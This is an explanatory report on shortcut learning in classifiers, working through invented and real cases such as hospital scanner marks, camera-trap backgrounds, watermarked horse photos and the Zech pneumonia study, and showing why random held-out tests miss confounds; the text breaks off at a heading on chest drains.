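# Shortcut learning in classifiers: confounds, COVID-19 imaging and the validation of AI-text detectors

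## How a classifier can pass its test for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier reaches the right answer by relying on something that merely accompanies what it should detect. For example, a program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays may respond to traces of the hospital that took the picture. It can then score very well on test images from the same hospitals and do badly elsewhere. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, lists photo classifiers that relied on photographers' tags and sentiment classifiers that relied on how often very common words appeared.

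A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a few categories. It may sort X-rays into "disease" and "no disease", or essays into "written by a person" and "written by a language model". An example's label is the category on record for it. The target signal is the property the label is meant to record, such as disease in the lung.

Nobody writes the decision rule of a modern classifier by hand. Developers collect labelled examples and choose a broad family of possible rules, such as everything that a neural network of a given size can compute. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring down the average error on the examples:

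average error of f = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the rule, the x's are the n inputs, the y's are their labels, and the loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. No term in the formula depends on why a prediction is right.

A flexible rule can bring this average close to zero by memorising chance details of the training examples, and then do poorly on new ones. This fault is called overfitting. To detect it, developers usually shuffle the examples and set a random portion aside before training. They then use that portion for an in-distribution test, which is a test on held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data. For example, they might train a classifier on 8,000 images from one hospital and test it on 2,000 others from the same hospital. An external test uses examples from sources that contributed nothing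 to training, such as images from a hospital in another city. A source is the place, device, corpus or pipeline an example came from.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the simplest score, but medical studies more often report others. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, so if it flags 90 of 100 patients, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is the share that it wrongly flags. A classifier that flags 5 of 100 healthy people has a specificity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Most classifiers produce a score and leave the cut-off to the user, and moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all cut-offs. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of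 diagnostic biomarkers*, define it as the probability that a random diseased person scores above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.80 means this happens in 80 of every 100 pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

A confounder is a factor tied to both the label and the input in the collected data. Age is a common one. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) trained a standard network to distinguish the brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people. The patients averaged 51 years and the healthy group 45, and age changes how a brain looks. The researchers then tested the network on a subset in which both groups had the same age distribution. It correctly identified 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones, which would be expected if it had partly learned to treat signs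 of age as signs of HIV.

### An invented example: the scanner mark

Suppose a hospital has collected 10,000 chest images, half from people with a certain disease and half from people without it. One clue in the images is a shadow in the lung that the disease causes. The shadow appears in 4,000 of the 5,000 diseased patients and, for other reasons, in 1,000 of the 5,000 healthy ones, so its presence or absence matches the diagnosis 80% of the time. The other clue is a small mark that one of the hospital's two scanners prints in the corner. The hospital sends most of its very ill patients to that scanner, so the mark appears on 4,750 of the diseased images and 250 of the healthy ones. Its presence or absence matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, even though the disease does not cause it.

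The sign rule labels an image "disease" when the shadow is present, and the mark rule does so when the mark is present. The developers put a random 8,000 images into the training set and keep 2,000 for testing. In training, the mark rule gets about 7,600 images right and the sign rule about 6,400. On the held-out images, the counts are about 1,900 and 1,600. These figures vary with the random split, usually by a percentage point or less, but the mark rule still gets more images right.

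At a second hospital, both scanners print the mark on half of their images, whether or not the patient has the disease. Among 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy people, the mark rule flags 500 of each, so it is right half the time. A third hospital uses the marking scanner for routine check-ups and the other scanner for the very ill, so the mark appears on 50 of the 1,000 diseased images and 950 of the 1,000 healthy ones. The mark rule classifies 100 of these 2,000 images correctly. The sign rule is right 80% of the time at all three hospitals, provided that the disease looks the same in each.

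| Images | Sign rule | Mark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, first hospital | 80% | 95% |
| Held-out test set, first hospital | 80% | 95% |
| Second hospital, mark unrelated to disease | 80% | 50% |
| Third hospital, link reversed | 80% | 5% |

The mark rule would fail less noticeably at a hospital whose scanners print no mark. It would call everyone healthy, so its specificity would be 100% and its sensitivity zero.

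A classifier that weighs both clues gives the same yes-or-no answers here as one that uses only the mark. If the two clues err independently of each other, a mark multiplies the odds of disease by 19 (95 to 5), while a missing shadow divides them by 4 (80 to 20). An image with a mark and no shadow is therefore still more likely than not to come from a diseased patient, at odds of 19 to 4. Whenever the clues conflict, the best guess for the collected data follows the mark, and the shadow affects only the classifier's confidence.

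### What a random split can and cannot guarantee

The held-out score repeated the training score for a simple reason. Write Y for the label, S for the sign and M for the mark. Shuffling deals all combinations of the three to both sets in the same proportions, so that, apart from chance variation,

P(Y, S, M | training set) = P(Y, S, M | test set)

The accuracy of any rule f on the test set is the total probability of the combinations it gets right:

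accuracy of f = sum of P(y, s, m | test set) over all y, s, m for which f(s, m) = y

Every term on the right-hand side of the formula describes the collected data. The accuracy of the mark rule at another hospital equals the share of that hospital's images on which mark and label agree, which does not appear in the formula. That share can be 95%, 50% or 5% without changing the test score. The same is true of AUC, sensitivity and specificity if they are computed from the same held-out images.

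The developers therefore cannot tell from the 95% score whether the classifier relies on the lung or on the scanner. If the shadow had also been right 95% of the time, the two rules would have scored the same, and testing on more held-out images would not have shown a difference between them. The test does support a narrower claim, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. That guarantee holds for the first hospital as long as it keeps sending its patients to the same scanners.

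The held-out images contain a little more information than their average score conveys. The mark contradicts the label on about 100 of the 2,000 images. The mark rule gets all of these wrong, while the sign rule gets about 80 right. Scoring such groups separately, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation, would expose the mark rule, but only to someone who already suspected the mark and had a record of which images carry it. If every diseased patient had gone to one scanner and every healthy person to the other, there would be no contradicting images to score.

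In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object that researchers who split a dataset at random often call the two parts "independent", even though both come from the same source. They add that a very large sample leaves little overfitting to detect, so testing on the held-out part yields no new information. Large image collections come closest to this situation. The more data developers gather from the first hospital, the more closely the test result matches the result on the training data.

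Shuffling can even remove evidence that the developers had. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes shuffling as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and gives the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets held similar blends of writers. The mixing discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next, which is needed to separate stable clues from accidental ones.

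Arjovsky and colleagues also tested a real network on a version of the scanner example. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that predictions based on the digit's shape could be right only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training collection, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test collection. A rule using only colour would score 85% in training, if the two collections are of equal size, and 10% at test. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The same kind of network, given only greyscale images, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The network trained on coloured images evidently made some use of shape, since it did slightly better than the colour rule in both training and test, but colour decided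 most of its answers.

This example is artificial, and its reversal is stronger than most hospitals would produce, but researchers still use the same kind of setup. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) illustrate the risk with a correlation that is positive in the training data and negative in the test data. They name scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital workflows among the real-life origins of such correlations.

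### Shortcut learning and the nested sets of rules

The term "shortcut learning" became common in this field largely through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. It argues that many separately reported failures share one structure, which had already been called "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", among other names. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them.) In this report, a shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label in the collected data from a cue other than the target signal, and that fails when the link between the cue and the label breaks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*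 (2026) makes this testable by specifying that the failure occurs when the cue is "removed, reversed, or transported". The hospitals in the scanner example cover all three cases.

Geirhos and colleagues explain the idea with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate the two, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. A small three-layer network learned the task and did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

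From this, Geirhos and colleagues group the possible rules into nested sets. The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel, which all the images do. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data. Some of these only memorise that data and fail on fresh images from the same collection. The rules that also pass the in-distribution test form a smaller set, which for stars and moons includes rules based on shape, location and pixel count. The innermost set holds the rules that still work when the data change in ways that ought not to matter, and here only shape qualifies. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the in-distribution test but fall outside the innermost set. Researchers differ on who decides what ought not to matter, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the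 beholder".

The picture places the intended rule among the rules that pass the in-distribution test. That fits the stars and moons, where shape is a perfect clue, but not the scanner example, where the sign rule scores 80% and would fail a test with a 90% threshold. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. When a sound rule and a shortcut score equally well, training returns one or the other more or less arbitrarily, and the result can depend on something as trivial as the random numbers it starts from. When the shortcut scores higher, as the mark does, developers who choose by test score will always choose the shortcut.

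## What makes a feature a shortcut

In the invented hospital example, the scanner mark was a shortcut by stipulation: the disease did not cause the mark, and other hospitals used their scanners differently. Real data come with no such guarantee, so developers need a test that they can apply to a particular feature. A feature is any property of the input that a rule can use, such as a mark, a shadow or the colour of a background. The earlier definition of a shortcut amounts to three conditions on the feature that a rule relies on:

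1. It predicts the label in the collected data.
2. It is not the target signal, or part of it.
3. Its link to the label can break where people will use the classifier.

For a feature that is either present or absent, one ratio measures the link:

strength of link = P(feature present | positive) / P(feature present | negative)

A ratio of 1 means that the presence of the feature carries no information about the label. For the scanner mark, the ratio was 19 at the first hospital, 1 at the second and 1/19 at the third. The ratio stays the same if the disease only becomes rarer, so that change alone does not break the link between the feature and the label. The condition about the target signal has no formula, because it depends on what people want the label to record.

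Each condition is needed to exclude features that nobody would call shortcuts. Suppose the first hospital's scanners had printed the mark at random. The mark would still not be a sign of disease, and it might be linked to disease elsewhere. But no rule based on it would beat chance on held-out images from that first hospital, so any such rule would fail an ordinary test.

A shortcut must be something other than the target signal. A lung shadow, for example, predicts disease, but it would do so less reliably in a country where a different illness often causes the same shadow. A classifier that relies on the shadow would do worse there, even though it would be using the feature its developers intended. If a weaker link to the disease were enough to make the shadow a shortcut, every imperfect symptom would be one.

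A feature is a shortcut only if its link to the label can break in the cases the classifier is meant to handle. A coin-sorting machine, for example, uses a coin's diameter to identify its value. The mint sets both, so the machine is right about every genuine coin. If the owner also wants it to catch forgeries, diameter becomes a shortcut, because a forgery can have the same diameter as a genuine coin. The machine itself has not changed.

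Some researchers instead use causation to distinguish shortcuts from other features. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe several research communities as sharing the goal of making models rely on causally relevant features and ignore confounding signals. Causation is a useful but incomplete guide, because a feature such as old age can contribute to a disease and still mislead a classifier where most of the patients are young.

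### How a confounder enters the data

A feature can become a shortcut when a confounder causes both it and the label. Old age, for example, raises the risk of many lung diseases and also thins the bones, which are visible on a chest X-ray. Thin bones therefore predict lung disease, although neither causes the other. The strength of this link depends on the mix of ages, so thin bones are a weak predictor of lung disease in a nursing home, where nearly everyone is old.

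The feature can also be a consequence of the label. Doctors treat patients they find to be ill, and some treatments, such as chest drains, are visible in the image. This link disappears when a hospital uses the classifier on untreated patients, which is when a diagnosis would help most.

Selection into the dataset can create a link between two things that are unrelated in the population. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 10% have a lung disease and 10% have a broken rib, independently of each other. The hospital X-rays everyone with either condition and nobody else.

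| Group | In the town | In the hospital's data |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and broken rib | 100 | 100 |
| Disease only | 900 | 900 |
| Broken rib only | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |

In the hospital's data, every patient without a broken rib has the disease, because people with neither condition did not come in. The rule "no broken rib means disease" is right for 1,800 of the 1,900 patients, or 95%. In a screening programme for the whole town, it would be right for 1,800 of 10,000 people, or 18%. Developers produce the same pattern more directly when they gather positive examples from one place and negative examples from another.

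### Overfitting and the signature of a source

Overfitting and shortcuts can both produce an excellent training score, but a held-out test reveals only overfitting. Experiments on identifying which dataset an example came from illustrate the difference.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of twelve object-recognition image collections a picture came from. It was right for 39% of test images, against 8% for guessing. The collections had different aims, and some contained mostly city streets while others contained mostly single objects, so the researchers repeated the test using only cut-out pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, for instance, and another had many racing cars.

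Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and three far larger and more varied collections from the web. Their network identified the source of held-out images with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Liu and He then drew three artificial "datasets" at random from a single collection, so there was no real difference between them. When these sets were small enough, the network overfitted, reaching 100% accuracy in training by memorising individual images but only about 33% on held-out ones. With the real collections, the held-out score was high because the held-out images carried the same signatures as the training images.

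The source is the label in these experiments, so identifying it is not a shortcut. Identifying the source becomes a shortcut when some other label correlates with it, for example if all the images of tumours come from one collection and all the healthy images from another.

Researchers disagree about what the signatures consist of. Liu and He changed the colours of the images, blurred them or added noise, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to a trace that survives these changes. The collections differ in typical image size, and shrinking every image to a standard size leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. When the researchers fed three trained networks computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, with no objects in them,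 the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to the collection in which images of that size were most common. An extra resizing step, which blurs the traces, cut accuracy on real images from 84–87% to 68–72%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by content without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They infer that the collections differ little in content, which goes further than the evidence supports. Automatic grouping finds the main divisions in subject matter, which need not be the ones that separate the datasets, and a simple classifier trained on the same content features still identified 67% of the sources correctly. Size traces clearly explain a good part of the original result, but how much content adds is still uncertain, and either kind of difference is a problem for a developer who mixes sources.

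### Distribution shift and the camera traps

Distribution shift is any difference between the collected data and the data a classifier is used on. It can lower accuracy even when the classifier uses no shortcut, for example if fog hides the animals in a photograph. So although a shortcut fails only under some shift, lower accuracy under shift does not prove that the classifier learned a shortcut.

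Camera traps are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a model trained on African camera-trap images fell from 84.77% accuracy to 16.17% on American ones. The species, light and vegetation changed along with the background, so the fall does not measure how much the model relied on background.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, where the same species occur throughout. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the gap. However, each location had its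 own mix, which made the background informative about the species.

Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on images cropped to the animal. Its error was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Some of the remaining gap may come from the strip of background left in each crop, and some from lighting and camera angle, which change how the animal itself looks.

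Later papers state the finding more strongly. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) attributes the inflated scores at familiar locations largely to models exploiting the repeated background, and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes camera-trap models as tending to "learn the cameras as much as the animals". The 2018 results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it, though they do show that a score from familiar locations is a poor guide to performance at new ones. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites a similar fall, from 95.6% to 68.7%, for a classifier trained on images from Canadian parks.

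The fall in accuracy is not inevitable. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested a system that first locates the animal and then classifies the cropped picture. It identified the species correctly in 90.1% of 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from its training sources. Two models that locate and identify animals in one step, trained on the same regional data, reached about 55%. The systems also used different underlying networks, so cropping may not explain the whole difference.

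### Adversarial perturbations and label leakage

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a classifier err. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine article by Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis, counts the resulting failures as shortcut learning, but this fits only some cases. Geirhos and colleagues mention predictive patterns in images that are almost invisible to people, and an attacker who adds such a pattern exploits a feature that meets all three conditions. But an attacker can also search for any input on which the classifier's rule behaves oddly. If the added pattern predicts nothing in the collected data, the weakness it exposes is not a shortcut.

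Label leakage occurs when the input contains a record of the answer, such as a file name that includes the diagnosis or a field listing the drug a doctor prescribed after making it. A leaked answer meets the three conditions in an extreme form, because it predicts the label almost perfectly but does not exist yet when the classifier is used. Developers can usually fix this by deleting the field, but they cannot delete a hospital's style of imaging from an X-ray. People also use "leakage" for a different fault, in which images of the same patient appear in both the training and the test set. This inflates the held-out score by rewarding memorisation, even if the classifier uses no shortcut.

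### Tanks, wolves and horses

The best-known example of a shortcut is probably fictional. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network passed a test on held-out photographs but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures came from one kind of weather and all the empty scenes from another. The story still illustrates all three conditions, with weather as the feature.

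*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects dozens of versions of the story, found no original source. The versions disagree on nearly everything, including the decade, the nationality of the tanks, and whether the network relied on clouds, the time of day or the film processing. In some, the network fails on held-out pictures, which would be overfitting. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert dropped the word when he retold it in a book that year.

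The essay does find a plausible origin for the story. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a real tank detector for aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the results. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk on tank detection at about that time and suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suggestion, and people may have started repeating it as fact.

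The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in this way, partly because developers now deliberately vary the brightness and colour of training images. That is reasonable for brightness, but such variation removes only the cues it disturbs. Saleknia and Sabokrou varied colour, cropping and blur in training, and their networks still picked up the size traces.

For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the image had snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course.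 Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After they saw attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Part of the change may come from looking at the same pictures a second time, since no group did so without the maps. The experiment is evidence about how people judge classifiers. It cannot show how often snow misleads classifiers built for real use, although retellings often present it as if it could.

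The horse classifier is a stronger case, because nobody planned the shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image, and the other was a deep neural network. Both recognised horses well in the usual test. Attribution maps showed that the older classifier often relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the makers of the collection had gathered pictures automatically from Flickr, and many of the horse pictures carried a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the competition based on this collection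 overlooked the watermarks for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much better evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy at a new location, because only the tag had changed. The tag also helped on the test pictures, so this was not overfitting in the strict sense, although they describe the classifier as having "overfitted" the collection.

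Most horse pictures had no tag, and for those the classifier relied on the horse and rider or on the hurdles of a riding course. The deep network had learned from the same pictures, but its output hardly changed when the researchers removed the tag, so not every classifier will rely on a shortcut feature that is present in the data. The network did, however, partly use padding to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network's output changed markedly when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

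### When context is real evidence

A serious objection to the definition is that it seems odd to fault a classifier for using facts that help people avoid mistakes. Cows do usually stand on grass, and older people do get some diseases more often. SpeciesNet, a worldwide camera-trap classifier, uses context openly and filters its answers by the country where the camera stands, as Fergus describes. That is sensible for counting native animals, but it could harm a project looking for newly arrived species, because the filter might rule them out.

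Under this definition, whether context counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the classifier's purpose. Torralba and Efros made a similar point about datasets when they wrote that a bias-free picture of the visual world makes little sense "without specifying the observer and the task". Developers can address this by specifying, before testing, which patients or objects the classifier is for, when it will be applied to them, and what its users will already know. If they write this down only after seeing the results, they can describe a use that suits whatever the classifier has learned.

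Suppose a model infers COVID-19 from a chest image and partly from the patient's age, which it may get from a form or from the bones in the image. Its data contain 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people, and 600 of the infected and 300 of the uninfected are over 60, so being over 60 doubles the odds of infection. Suppose also that age and the appearance of the lungs are independent within each group. If the odds of infection based on a 70-year-old's lungs are 2 to 3, or a 40% chance, age raises them to 4 to 3, or 57%, and the model classifies the patient as infected.

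Age is sound evidence of infection if a hospital wants the best estimate for its own arrivals and the age distributions of infected and uninfected arrivals don't change. It is not a shortcut for this use because its link to the label holds, even though age is not the disease itself.

Suppose a clinic in a university town adopts the model during an outbreak among students. Of 1,000 infected people there, 100 are over 60, compared with 300 of 1,000 uninfected people. Being over 60 now divides the odds of infection by three. The correct odds for the same 70-year-old are 2 to 9, or an 18% chance. The model is wrong because it relies on a link between age and infection that has reversed, which makes age a shortcut for this use.

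A third user might be a doctor who already knows the patient's age and wants to learn what the lungs add. She is in effect comparing the patient with others of the same age, among whom age cannot separate the infected from the uninfected. If she treats the model's 57% as evidence from the lungs alone and then adjusts for age herself, she counts age twice. She needs to know the model's accuracy among patients of similar age, because a high AUC over all ages could come largely from distinguishing older people from younger ones.

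The objection is weakest when the link comes from how someone assembled the data. If all the infected people in a collection were adults and all the uninfected people were children, being an adult would identify the infected perfectly in that collection but would be useless on an adult ward. Nothing about the disease would justify that rule. In less obvious cases, developers can use a statement of the intended use to identify which link to check. They still have to check it, for instance by comparing the ages of infected and uninfected patients at the clinic where the model will run.

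## Marks left by hospitals and by treatment

Real medical images contain many marks like the invented scanner mark. Some come from the hospital that produced the image. Others come from what doctors did after they suspected or found a disease, such as putting a tube in the chest or drawing on the skin in ink. Testing a classifier on images from another hospital can show whether it relies on marks from the hospital, because the other hospital leaves different ones. This test is less useful for marks from treatment, since doctors treat the same disease in much the same way almost everywhere.

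### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

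The researchers trained the same kind of network three times, once on NIH images, once on Mount Sinai images, and once on both. They kept all images of a given NIH or Mount Sinai patient on one side of the split to prevent leakage. They used the Indiana images only for external tests of the pneumonia networks. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
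|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's score on its own hospitals and its score elsewhere. The external score was significantly lower in three of them: when the NIH network was tested at Mount Sinai, when the Mount Sinai network was tested at NIH, and when the pooled network was tested in Indiana, where its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The two single-hospital networks showed no significant drop in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that their performance held up, because only 39 of the Indiana images had a pneumonia label. The NIH network's 95% confidence interval there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so wide that a real decline could have gone undetected.

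The pooled network scored highest on its own hospitals, at 0.931, and its score fell the most in Indiana. It still had the highest score there, although the intervals overlap, so the fall does not mean that pooling made the network worse. It is more likely that the 0.931 was too high an estimate of the network's performance.

### What the hospital alone is worth

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (both over 99.9%), and for 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). A pneumonia classifier could therefore identify the hospital from the image and use the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

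Developers can measure how well that guess performs with a source-only baseline, a classifier that receives only information that cannot contain the target signal. Zech and colleagues added one after outside reviewers had seen their analysis. Their baseline ignored the images, ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

The hospitals' case counts are enough to reproduce this figure approximately. Treat "comes from Mount Sinai" as a prediction of pneumonia. Its sensitivity, a, is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and its specificity, b, is the share of the other images that come from NIH. In a random pair of one positive and one negative, the positive ranks higher when it comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. The two tie when they come from the same hospital, and AUC counts a tie as half:

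AUC = ab + ½ × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = ½ × (a + b)

So for any score with only two values, AUC is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. In the full dataset, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images, and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 others:

a = 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915

b = 110,767 / 138,648 = 0.799

AUC = ½ × (0.915 + 0.799) = 0.857

The small difference from 0.861 arises because Zech and colleagues used only the test images, about a fifth of the total.

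The same counts help to explain the 0.931. In about 73% of all pairs, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to order them correctly. In another 18%, both images come from Mount Sinai, and in 7% both come from NIH. Suppose a model puts every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and within each hospital ranks images exactly as well as the pooled network did. Its AUC would be

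0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

This is almost the score the network achieved. The match doesn't prove that the network ranked images this way, but it means that 0.931 is no evidence of more skill at reading lungs than the network showed within the individual hospitals, where it scored 0.805 and 0.733. Pooling the training data had barely changed those two scores.

Specificity was likewise much higher on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images than on either hospital's images alone. Zech and colleagues set a cut-off for each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those cut-offs, it correctly left 70.6% of patients without pneumonia unflagged in the pooled set, compared with 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% in Indiana.

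Part of the link between hospital and pneumonia may reflect differences in labelling rather than illness. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so more pneumonia is expected there. But the software that labelled these images from radiologists' reports also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. NIH and Indiana used stricter labelling rules.

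### Changing only where the pneumonia cases came from

As with the camera traps, a lower score at a new location does not prove a shortcut. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, and human curators had labelled their images, while software had labelled the images from the other sites. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that held most such differences fixed.

They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In total, 5% of each cohort had pneumonia, with equal rates among men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out images from the same mixture and on the Indiana images. In the table, the AUC for the hospital alone is calculated from the cohort sizes with the formula above.

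| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network scored about as well on Indiana's images as on theirs. When the rates were unequal, its score on the training hospitals' images rose and was significantly higher than its score on Indiana's. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a lower score at a new hospital alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect followed. Easier-to-read images at Mount Sinai can't explain the rise, because moving cases to NIH would then have lowered the score, but the score rose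 whichever hospital had more of the cases.

The Indiana column is harder to interpret. All four unbalanced networks scored lower there than the balanced one, as expected if they relied on the hospital and so used less information from the lungs. But the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, and Zech and colleagues compared each network's Indiana score with its own home score, not with the balanced network's Indiana score. The experiment establishes that unequal rates inflate the home score, but only suggests that they also make a network worse elsewhere.

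Müller and Berens similarly found in 2026 that reliance on the shortcut depended on the degree of confounding in the training data. Their experiments included chest X-rays where the confounder was the patient's sex. At the extreme, when all the positives come from one hospital and all the negatives from another, as happened in some COVID-19 datasets, predicting from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 1.0.

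### Traces within a single hospital

Some hospital traces are visible, such as the small metal token that technicians put in the corner of an X-ray to show which side of the body is which. The tokens differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that their network used the tokens to identify hospitals but could also identify hospitals without them. They divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the corners would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers suspect that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images also reveal the source.

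The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the department helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked at the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

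### Chest drains

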